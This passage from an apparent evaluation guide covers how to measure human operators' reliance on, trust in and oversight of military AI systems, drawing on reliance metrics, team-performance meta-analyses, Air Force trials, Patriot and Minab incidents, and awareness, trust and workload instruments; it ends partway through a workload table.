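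The function *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. An operator who cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones has a *d′* of 0. At a given sensitivity, a higher *β* means that the operator needs stronger evidence before rejecting an output. The best value is:

*β** = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [cost of a wrongful override ÷ cost of a missed error]

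If the two errors cost the same, this equals the break-even ratio.

| | Operator of the 95% machine | Operator of the 90% machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 0.80 | 2.85 |
| Response bias, *β* | 2.7 | 13 |
| Best *β* at equal costs | 19 | 9 |

The operator of the 95% machine has trouble recognising errors and rejects outputs far too readily for such an accurate machine. Without better sensitivity, this operator would do best to accept almost everything. But if a missed error were ten times as harmful as a wrongful override, the best *β* would be 1.9, and the same operator would be slightly too reluctant to reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines calibrated trust using this threshold, which accounts for the relative harm of the two mistakes. Over-reliant people accept too readily for the stakes, and overly suspicious people reject too readily.

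Low sensitivity and a badly placed threshold probably need different remedies. A clearer display or better training might make errors easier to recognise, while telling operators how often the machine fails and the consequences of each mistake might move the threshold.

In a small trial, an operator may catch all ten planted errors. The hit rate is then 100%, for which *z* is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of planted errors, giving 10.5 out of 11, or 95.5%. The false-alarm rate needs the same correction.

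Signal detection can also set a ceiling on what a pair could achieve. For this purpose, Meyer and Kuchar measure how well the operator and the machine each detect the target itself, such as a military vehicle. If the operator's sensitivity is *d′*ₕ and that of a machine that gives only yes-or-no alerts is *d′*ₘ, the best combined sensitivity is roughly:

√(*d′*ₕ² + *d′*ₘ² − 0.3*d′*ₕ*d′*ₘ)

If the operator and the machine are both at 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the machine is at 2 and the operator at 1, the calculated result is only 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing even when weighing the evidence perfectly. An operator who trusts the machine too little would make the result worse. A buyer could run this calculation before paying for a large trial.

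### Published measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study AI advice call it appropriate reliance when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Counting how often people follow the AI does not measure this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. These people are always right if the third they reject is the wrong advice, but right only one-third of the time if all the advice they reject is correct.

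*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses several measures that compare the person's answer before and after seeing the advice.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final decisions that match the machine ÷ all decisions |
| Switch fraction | Decisions switched to match the machine ÷ decisions with initial disagreement |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Correct final decisions after initial disagreement ÷ decisions with initial disagreement |
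| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Times the person switched to the right answer ÷ cases where the person started wrong and the machine was right |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Times the person kept the right answer ÷ cases where the person started right and the machine was wrong |

RAIR and RSR both equal 100% for someone who always picks the better of the two answers. Both measures leave out cases where the person and machine agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine. This is a serious omission for a military buyer. Suppose the machine is wrong about 100 vehicles, and the analyst starts out right about 70 of them, keeps the right answer for 56 and never corrects the other 30. RSR is 80%, but *r* is only 56%. RSR excludes the 30 vehicles that both got wrong from the start, although they would still be errors in the mission.

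RAIR and RSR also require people to answer before they see the advice. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used such a procedure. An analyst with 20 seconds per vehicle will not record an answer before seeing the advice in service. Testers can measure *r* and *w* without a first answer, since they need only the machine's output, the final report and the correct answer.

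The review found no consensus on which measures to use, and even the same name can refer to different measures. In one common usage, over-reliance means following wrong advice, so its rate is 1 − *r*. But the review also lists a formula that divides the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements. Two suppliers could both report 10% over-reliance but have measured different things, which is a good reason for a standard to specify the formula.

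Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a measure that includes the costs of errors. Their baseline is the score of the person or the machine alone, whichever is better. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the available evidence, then chooses between them. They divide the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts:

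- Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

For example, say the baseline is 90 points, the benchmark 98 and the analysts' actual score 93. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the machine exactly as often as these analysts do would score 97. As shares of the 8 points available, the reliance loss is 1/8 and the discrimination loss 4/8. Getting the analysts to follow the machine more often or less often would therefore recover little, and the buyer should help them recognise its errors instead. The method is harder to apply than *r* and *w*, because testers have to estimate what the ideal decision-maker would do.

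### Limits of the model

The formula for *S* is exact for cases that testers have already observed, provided they compared each output before and after the operator acted, not just the totals. Reitich cites an experiment in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 arithmetic problems, then reviewed its own answers and ended with 183 right. Given only those totals, it could have corrected none of its nine errors or all of them.

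Predicting *r* is riskier than measuring it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) multiplies miss rates, so if a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, together they would miss only 6%. This holds if their errors are independent, but camouflage and fog can make an analyst and an algorithm miss the same hazards. If the AI also misses every hazard the person misses, together they miss 20%. The calculation also ignores false alarms.

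Rates measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time by day and 82% at night. Its accuracy would be about 95% in a trial with 80% daytime footage, but about 85% for a unit that flies 80% of its missions at night. Testers should therefore report *a*, *r* and *w* separately for each important condition.

Some tasks have no agreed right answer. If a commander changes a plan of attack that an AI suggested, it is not clear whether the commander has corrected or spoiled it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested reliance measures on classification tasks, where the truth is known. Reitich's version needs only a rule for success that testers fix in advance and apply to the plan before and after the change. A panel of officers could judge whether each plan is acceptable, but *S* would then depend on the panel.

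An operator may also be required because, as Berger and colleagues point out, a human expert can bear legal and ethical responsibility, unlike an algorithm. But giving someone authority does not guarantee that the person affects the outcome. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) apply a mathematical model to autonomous weapons and find that the human's causal contribution is often small even when the human has major functions. If the law requires an operator, the buyer can still use the difference between *S* and *a* to see how much accuracy is lost. With the 95% machine, the loss is 3.75 percentage points, and better training or a better display might reduce it while leaving the decision to a human.

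## What experiments and incidents show about operators using AI

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people work with an AI, mostly on civilian tasks. On average, people do better with the AI than without it, but the pair does worse than the better of the two working alone. There is much less military evidence. It consists of a few experiments, some trials that the US Air Force has described in press articles, and investigations of fatal incidents.

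### Comparing the pair with its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, it used Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread). People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

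The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns, using the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
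| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is only a hypothesis, but it makes sense. Someone who knows birds may notice a wrong label, but a person who does little better than guessing has no good basis for overruling the machine. If it is right, a better algorithm makes a task more like the hotel reviews. A buyer whose algorithm outperforms analysts should therefore expect the pair to do worse than the algorithm alone until a test shows otherwise.

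The performance of human-AI pairs fell most in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, such as when classifying a vehicle. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. Displaying explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore used AI agents to find and analyse newer studies, covering 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The pattern was the same. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53, but scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the newer result is a real replication.

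The newer analysis also found better results when the person and the AI handled separate parts of a task. This supports allocating functions carefully, although the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which conflicts with the earlier analysis. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each step.

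Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, or 9%, included the AI working alone. The rest can show whether a product helps its users, but not whether users with the product do better than the product alone. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which probably used older models than those on sale in late 2026. A stronger model would more often outperform its user, which is when the losses occur.

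### Identifying aircraft with a fallible adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did a military task. They had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Suggestions were right or wrong at random.

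The experiment was about automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI may therefore make people more willing to follow its advice. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones as well as the reverse, so they do not show how often the AI misled people.

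In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's suggestion against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

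The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the civilians in the comparison group responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were trusting the description. If soldiers take test results seriously, an inflated test report could mislead them more than it would mislead civilians.

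The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in 44% to 45% of rounds, which would suggest that the cadets' training had reduced over-reliance but not distrust. This figure is too doubtful to use as a wrongful override rate. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its count for cadets is 516, nearly all of the roughly 524 rounds that would have had any AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, advice in four rounds out of nine). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and the AI agreed.

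The same problem would affect the comparison on wrong advice. People who were already wrong, and whose answer the AI supported, would count as having resisted the advice. The civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, against 77% for the cadets, so this probably inflated their results more. The cadets' real advantage may therefore be larger than the paper reports.

Other differences between the groups are harder to correct for. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did were students answering questions for a little course credit, with no lives at stake.

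### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI on work much closer to real command. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies and a military software team spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, the people who coordinate aircraft and weapons during a fight. Three official articles give the results for 2025: Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026).

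| Trial | What the software did | Air Force figures |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommended actions to take against a target or other object | Teams decided seven times faster; the software produced three times as many valid solutions; its error rate was similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Recommendations took under 10 seconds; the software produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with similar accuracy |
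| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drew up courses of action | The best software produced plans in under a minute and 97% were viable; people took about 19 minutes and 48% were viable |

These differences are large, and the speed gain is probably real. But in DASH 1, the battle managers worked through a scenario without the tools before doing similar scenarios with them, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Having half of the teams start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

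DASH 3 compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, which favours the software because the best tool was picked after the results were known. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, and one participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefing for its software. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

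The 97% is the software's accuracy alone. The Air Force also has not published how many of the plans that officers and software produced together were viable, or how often officers fixed the remaining 3% or spoiled a good plan. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions", so the officers' editing may have mattered a great deal.

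More options can also create more work. In DASH 2, two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, although the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid solutions, and an officer who spent one second on each of the 6,000 would need 100 minutes. The software would have to rank or filter the solutions, and the test would have to measure whether the officer notices when the software ranks an invalid one first.

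In May 2026, the Air Force connected three kinds of tool so that each one's output became the next one's input. If each tool were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right only 73% of the time unless someone caught the errors in between. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was still underway. The clearest figure is one captain's report that their team completed five or six taskings with the tool in the time that one had taken a week earlier.

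*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) reports that the operators in that trial also evaluated the software, while developers sat behind them and changed it in response. This is a good way to improve a product, but operators who have helped shape a tool are no longer typical users of it. The Air Force may already have better evidence. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) reports that Air Force researchers collected performance data and studied human factors in a later sprint, but it gives no results.

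### What the Patriot crews accepted

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but its operators, like the users of many AI products, had to decide whether to believe a machine's classification.

The Patriot battery's software identified the Tornado to its operators as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming directly at them. According to The Cove, the software's pre-programmed criteria were broad enough to cover missiles from around the world, and the Tornado fitted them. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircrew to be working, FlightGlobal (2004) reports. The battery was operating autonomously, which in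 this case meant separately from the rest of its network, not that it fired by itself.

The Patriot battery that shot down the RAF Tornado followed its self-defence rules. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* explains that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The British inquiry blamed no single cause. The Independent's *'Friendly fire' protection failed in shot-down Tornado* reports that Ivor Caplin, a defence minister, said the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment had failed.

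Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded in its public summary that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The panel also criticised the equipment used to tell friend from foe, a weakness it called "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

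A test that fired only at missiles would not have exposed the problem, because missiles did meet the software's criteria. Testers could have discovered that the criteria were too broad without involving any operators, by simulating friendly aircraft flying typical routes home with their identification equipment switched off. To learn whether crews would catch the error, testers would have needed crews with the standard training, cut off from headquarters as the real battery was. The simulator could then have shown them both misclassified aircraft and missiles. Testers would count both the aircraft that crews spared and the missiles they failed to stop, because a crew that never fired would spare every aircraft.

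Repeating the test with a working link to headquarters, or with extra training on false alarms, would have shown which remedy helped most. Giving the crew more authority might not have been enough on its own, because a crew that trusts the machine can still approve its mistakes.

Teaching crews to distrust machines is also risky. In 1988, the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. A crew with this kind of distrust would score well on a test made up entirely of machine errors.

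### Minab and the evidence for human review

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that at least one US missile had struck the school and that the US government had not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon had still not formally released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Newsweek reports that about 120 children were killed, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. The school shares a block with buildings that Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy uses, and Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful military target.

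Most of what the public knows about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation held the United States responsible. By this account, officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a more serious allegation from three CNN sources that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about it.

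The role of AI is less clear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the military used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. Maven combines data from many sources and uses AI to support targeting. Some press reports blame over-reliance on AI for the Minab strike. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

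These accounts do not establish whether AI proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list or merely displayed a record that people had entered years earlier. They also do not show that a reviewer trusted the AI too much. Outdated target data can kill civilians without any AI, so Minab is not yet evidence of automation bias. It does show what an evaluator would need to know before accepting that "a human reviewed the target":

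- What the software contributed, and which facts came from older databases
- What the reviewer saw, including the age of the data and any alerts
- How long the reviewer spent on the target, and how many others were waiting
- Whether the reviewer could stop the strike or demand new imagery
- How often reviewers rejected targets or dismissed alerts, and why
- Whether anyone checked the target against an independent source

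The independent source is especially important because a reviewer who compares a target's coordinates with the same outdated database that produced them will find that they match. Having ten reviewers check against that database would add hardly any protection.

The time operators have to review each target also matters. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If 20 people had split the review of 1,000 targets over one 12-hour shift, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. Planners may have approved many of the targets long before the war, in which case the age of the approvals matters more than the pace on the day. An evaluator would need the records to know when the targets were approved.

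Before a war, testers could run an exercise at the pace expected in combat and plant outdated records among current ones. The share of planted records that reviewers catch would be a correction rate for this error. Testers should also vary the number of alerts. If most targets carry a warning about old data, staff may learn to dismiss all such warnings, and even a working alert would then prevent very few errors.

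### Which findings apply to trained crews

Military crews using AI may well perform worse than the better of the crew or the AI working alone, since Vaccaro and colleagues found this shortfall with largely different kinds of AI, and the participants in their earlier analysis ranged from students to doctors. The size of the loss is much less certain for any particular product. More than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average loss could be badly wrong for a missile crew. In the newer analysis, people recruited through online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants did, which suggests that professionals could do better.

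It is uncertain whether military training reduces automation bias or makes it worse. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, but the Patriot crews trusted their system, as they had learned to do. Kahn and colleagues also cannot say which part of a West Point education helped, or whether sergeants and experienced officers would do as well. A buyer therefore has to test crews who have had the same training as the crews who will use the system.

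The cadets' 8.3% may also be too optimistic an estimate for crews in service. The cadets received wrong suggestions about half the time, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A product in service might be right for weeks before it makes a serious mistake, and no published result from the cadets or the DASH trials shows how a crew would respond.

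## Measuring what operators understand, trust and can manage

Two crews can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose both report 90% of the military vehicles in a trial. One crew knows that the software is less reliable at dusk and checks its marks more carefully then. The other accepts almost every mark and does well because little of the trial footage was shot at dusk. A buyer who sees only the scores would expect the crews to do equally well in a northern winter, when poor light lasts for much of the day. Testers need diagnostic measures to tell the crews apart. These cover what operators understand and notice, how far they trust the machine and how hard they have to work.

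After a failure, these measures also help the supplier tell whether the display, the training or the workload needs to change, which a low score alone does not show.

In April 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a voluntary guide to testing human systems integration in AI products. It names 13 concepts, which fall into seven groups. In the drone example, the groups lead to questions like these:

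| Group | Question for testers | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system and its limits | Does the analyst know when the software will fail? | Predicting its next output |
| Information quality | Are the pictures and records on the screen correct and current? | Comparing the screen with the true scene |
| Situational awareness | Does the analyst know what is happening on the ground? | Questions during a pause in the simulation |
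| Explanations | Do the software's reasons help the analyst spot a wrong mark? | Correction and wrongful override rates with and without them |
| Trust and reliance | Does the analyst use the software when it helps and ignore it when it does not? | Questionnaires and observed choices |
| Workload | Could the analyst cope with more vehicles? | Ratings of demand and effort |
| Action | Can the analyst carry out a decision in time? | Time from decision to effect |

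Testers can measure the quality of operators' information and their ability to act without asking them how they feel. For a gun that shoots down drones, testers could tell the operator at a random moment to stop the gun, and time how long that takes. If the operator is quick in this test but slow in realistic trials, the delay comes from recognising the danger rather than from the controls.

The other groups are harder to measure because they mostly concern what someone is thinking. CDAO acknowledges that several of its concepts have no scale suited to military testing, so testers have to borrow instruments from fields such as aviation and psychology.

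### Predicting the machine's next output

A direct way to test understanding is to show operators a situation and ask what the machine will do. For example, an analyst might watch a video clip and predict whether the software will mark the vehicle correctly.

The choice of clips affects the score. If the software is 95% accurate and testers pick clips at random, an analyst who always predicts success will be right about 95% of the time without understanding anything. Testers should therefore include many failures and score failures and successes separately. Suppose the software failed on 20 clips and succeeded on another 20. An analyst who correctly predicts 14 of the failures (70%) and wrongly predicts failure for four of the successes (20%) has a sensitivity, *d′*, of about 1.4. Guessing would give about 0.

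The answers are right or wrong, which makes this test easier to defend than asking people whether they understand the software. But an analyst who predicts failures well when given time to think may still accept wrong marks with only 20 seconds per vehicle. Testers should check whether people who predict better also correct more errors, and they need new clips after each software update.

Explanations need a similar check, because an explanation can make a machine seem more accurate than it is. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), an Institute for Defense Analyses report on trust questionnaires, belongs to a line of research that treats understanding as part of trust. It cites a finding by Nourani and colleagues that explanations which make sense to people can change how accurate a system seems, whatever its real accuracy. Testers should therefore compare the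 decisions of analysts who see explanations with those of analysts who do not, because asking whether analysts liked the explanations would reward persuasive ones.

### Freezing the screen to test awareness

The most widely used definition of situational awareness has three levels: perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests all three. Testers stop a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask operators about the situation. They then compare the answers with those of experts who knew everything that was happening.

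For the drone analyst, a question about perception might be how many marked vehicles nobody has checked yet. A question about understanding might be which marks are doubtful because of the poor light, and one about projection might be which vehicle will reach the bridge first.

Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, brought together 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies and recommended SAGAT as current best practice. They advise testers to:

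- give operators three to five practice trials
- wait at least three minutes before the first freeze, then leave three to six minutes between freezes
- freeze the scenario at least two or three times, at random moments
- ask about 10 to 15 questions in each freeze and finish within two minutes
- keep the scores for different freezes and levels of awareness separate

An operator who has two minutes to answer 15 questions has eight seconds for each. Three freezes would produce 45 answers per operator and lengthen the trial by up to six minutes.

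SAGAT is better supported by evidence than the alternatives. In 152 studies where researchers expected awareness to differ between conditions, for example because of a new display, it detected the difference in 85.5% of them, and in 94% of the 64 that used the technique as intended. But all of the favourable evidence comes from two earlier reviews. Moens and colleagues note that this raises doubts about its independence, although the reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Published studies may also use better questions than a busy test team would write. There is little evidence on whether SAGAT gives consistent results.

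Some critics argue that the questions change what operators notice. An analyst who was just asked to recall how many vehicles were unchecked may start counting them. Freezing a live exercise is also impractical when aircraft are in the air.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze by asking one question at a time while the operator keeps working with the displays visible. Testers record the accuracy and speed of the answers. But SPAM detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and operators can put off a question until they are less busy, so the results can reflect workload as well as awareness. SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while none of the 11 studies that examined SAGAT found such harm.

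Asking operators to rate their own awareness is much cheaper, but CDAO warns that self-reports show only perceived awareness. Moens and colleagues found the same problem with the most popular self-rating, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). In most studies, SART scores did not correlate significantly with SAGAT or SPAM results. SART scores do correlate with confidence and workload, and people who have just succeeded at a task may rate their awareness too highly.

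Self-ratings can still be useful alongside a test with right answers. An analyst who answers half of the questions correctly but feels fully aware is unlikely to ask for help. The Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness technique records both the operator's answer and their confidence in it, so testers can compare confidence with accuracy.

Evaluations need to measure task performance as well as situation awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two. An analyst may understand what is happening but have no time to report it. Awareness also depends on what the display shows and what colleagues pass on, so a low score may not be the operator's fault.

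### What eye tracking can add

An eye tracker can monitor an analyst continuously without interrupting the work, and show whether the analyst looked at a vehicle before accepting the software's mark on it. If analysts accept marks on vehicles they never looked at, testers have good evidence that the analysts did not check those marks.

Eye tracking covers only perception, and operators can look at something without understanding it. Its link to other awareness measures is also inconsistent. Of ten studies that Moens and colleagues describe as using both eye tracking and a version of SAGAT, four found a significant correlation between the two. Measures of where and how long people look did better than blinking and pupil size, which can also change with workload or emotion.

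Eye trackers also need adjusting for each person, can be uncomfortable with glasses and become less reliable in changing light. They suit an analyst's fixed workstation much better than a soldier moving between sunlight and shade.

### What trust questionnaires measure

IDA researchers developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), in which people rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations," and five concern performance, such as "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds." A higher average means more trust.

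In April 2022, Porter and Fealing recommended TOAST for any user of any system, including to predict when operators would misuse a machine or stop using it. An experiment they reported three months later gives less reason for confidence. The 294 online participants sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings, either by hand or with an automated system called Helper that was 90% or 60% accurate. In the last part, they chose whether to let Helper sort each group of four pictures, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for every mistake. More people sorted by hand as the penalties rose.

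TOAST scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how strongly a participant's choices changed with the penalty. This doesn't show whether people with higher scores used Helper more, because someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both show no response to the penalty. Porter and Fealing's interpretation, that TOAST failed to predict reliance, therefore goes further than the result supports. The participants also earned $2 at most, so the stakes were far lower than in combat.

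TOAST scores did respond to performance, falling in the first part of the experiment among people using the 60% accurate Helper but not among those using the 90% version. In the last part, they fell for both groups, although neither version had become less accurate. Perhaps people disliked having to commit to four decisions at once, or the penalties made them more cautious. A buyer comparing TOAST scores from two trials should therefore check that both trials asked people to do the same thing.

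*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) also tested an older questionnaire, the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, on newer kinds of AI. In its first two studies, 540 people read about systems such as a self-driving car or a medical diagnosis app. Those who read about a better-performing or more honest system reported much more trust. Trust scores also strongly predicted whether people intended to use the systems, and a new three-item version showed similar patterns. But these participants never used the systems, and their intentions may change after a first bad experience.

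The US Army has tried to write a trust questionnaire for soldiers, because general ones leave out matters such as the danger of hitting friendly troops. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers, many of whom used or watched armed drones and four-legged robots. Some questions asked soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy". The answers formed four groups, one of which made little sense, instead of the pattern expected if all the questions measured trust. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". Some questions were confusing because they asked about two things at once.

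Another approach is to write questions for each machine and task. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) describes a pilot of this approach for test engineers. The tailored questions made the scores easier to interpret, but some participants appeared to copy and paste their answers. Researchers are still studying how the scores relate to behaviour.

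A buyer should not require a minimum trust score, because a supplier could meet it with a display that makes the product look reliable. The score would be most misleading for a product that performs badly.

### Checking whether reliance follows accuracy

Testers can measure calibrated trust by comparing how often people rely on a machine in different conditions with how well it performs in those conditions. In the earlier made-up example, the system does worse at night. For each batch of footage, analysts choose whether to use the software's marks or search by eye, and when they use the software, they accept all of its marks.

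| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Software's accuracy | 98% | 82% |
| Analysts' accuracy by eye | 90% | 86% |
| Group A's use of the software | 95% of batches | 93% of batches |
| Group A's overall accuracy | 97.6% | 82.3% |
| Group B's use of the software | 70% of batches | 15% of batches |
| Group B's overall accuracy | 95.6% | 85.4% |

Group A hardly changes its behaviour when the software gets worse, and would do 3.7 points better at night by searching only by eye. Group B reacts to the change but uses the software too little by day. Group A would have looked better in a trial held only in daylight, and its problem would not have shown up.

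The analysts' accuracy by eye matters as much as the software's. If their unaided accuracy fell to 70% at night, the software would still be the better choice, and group A would be right to use it heavily. Testers therefore need to measure people's unaided accuracy in each condition before deciding that anyone relies too much on the software.

A questionnaire can then help explain group A's behaviour. If the group's trust ratings are the same for day and night, the analysts probably have not noticed that the software gets worse, and training or a clearer warning might help. If their ratings fall but they keep using it, they may be short of time or think their commander expects them to use it.

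This comparison works only if crews can choose whether to use the system. CDAO points out that a test that requires them to use it can't show whether they would choose to. Such a test can still measure what the crew and machine achieve together, but crews may leave a system switched off in service even if it performed well when they had to use it. Testers could run some trials in which crews must use the system and others in which they decide.

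People also need time to settle into a steady way of using a system. In Porter and Fealing's experiment, participants made an average of 15 decisions before their use of Helper became steady, and 12% never reached that point. A short trial could therefore measure people whose use of the system is still changing. Operators of a real weapon may take much longer to settle, because its serious failures are rarer than Helper's.

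### Measuring workload

A crew may stay accurate for a while by working harder. If an analyst still reports 90% of vehicles when the rate rises from 40 to 60 an hour, but finds the work exhausting, that performance may not last an eight-hour shift.

The most popular workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, describe how they drew on 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations. People rate six aspects of a task. In the full version, they also compare every pair of aspects and pick the one that contributed more to the workload. This gives 15 choices, which serve as weights. Here is an example for one analyst:

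| Aspect | Rating (0 to 100) | Times picked |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 |
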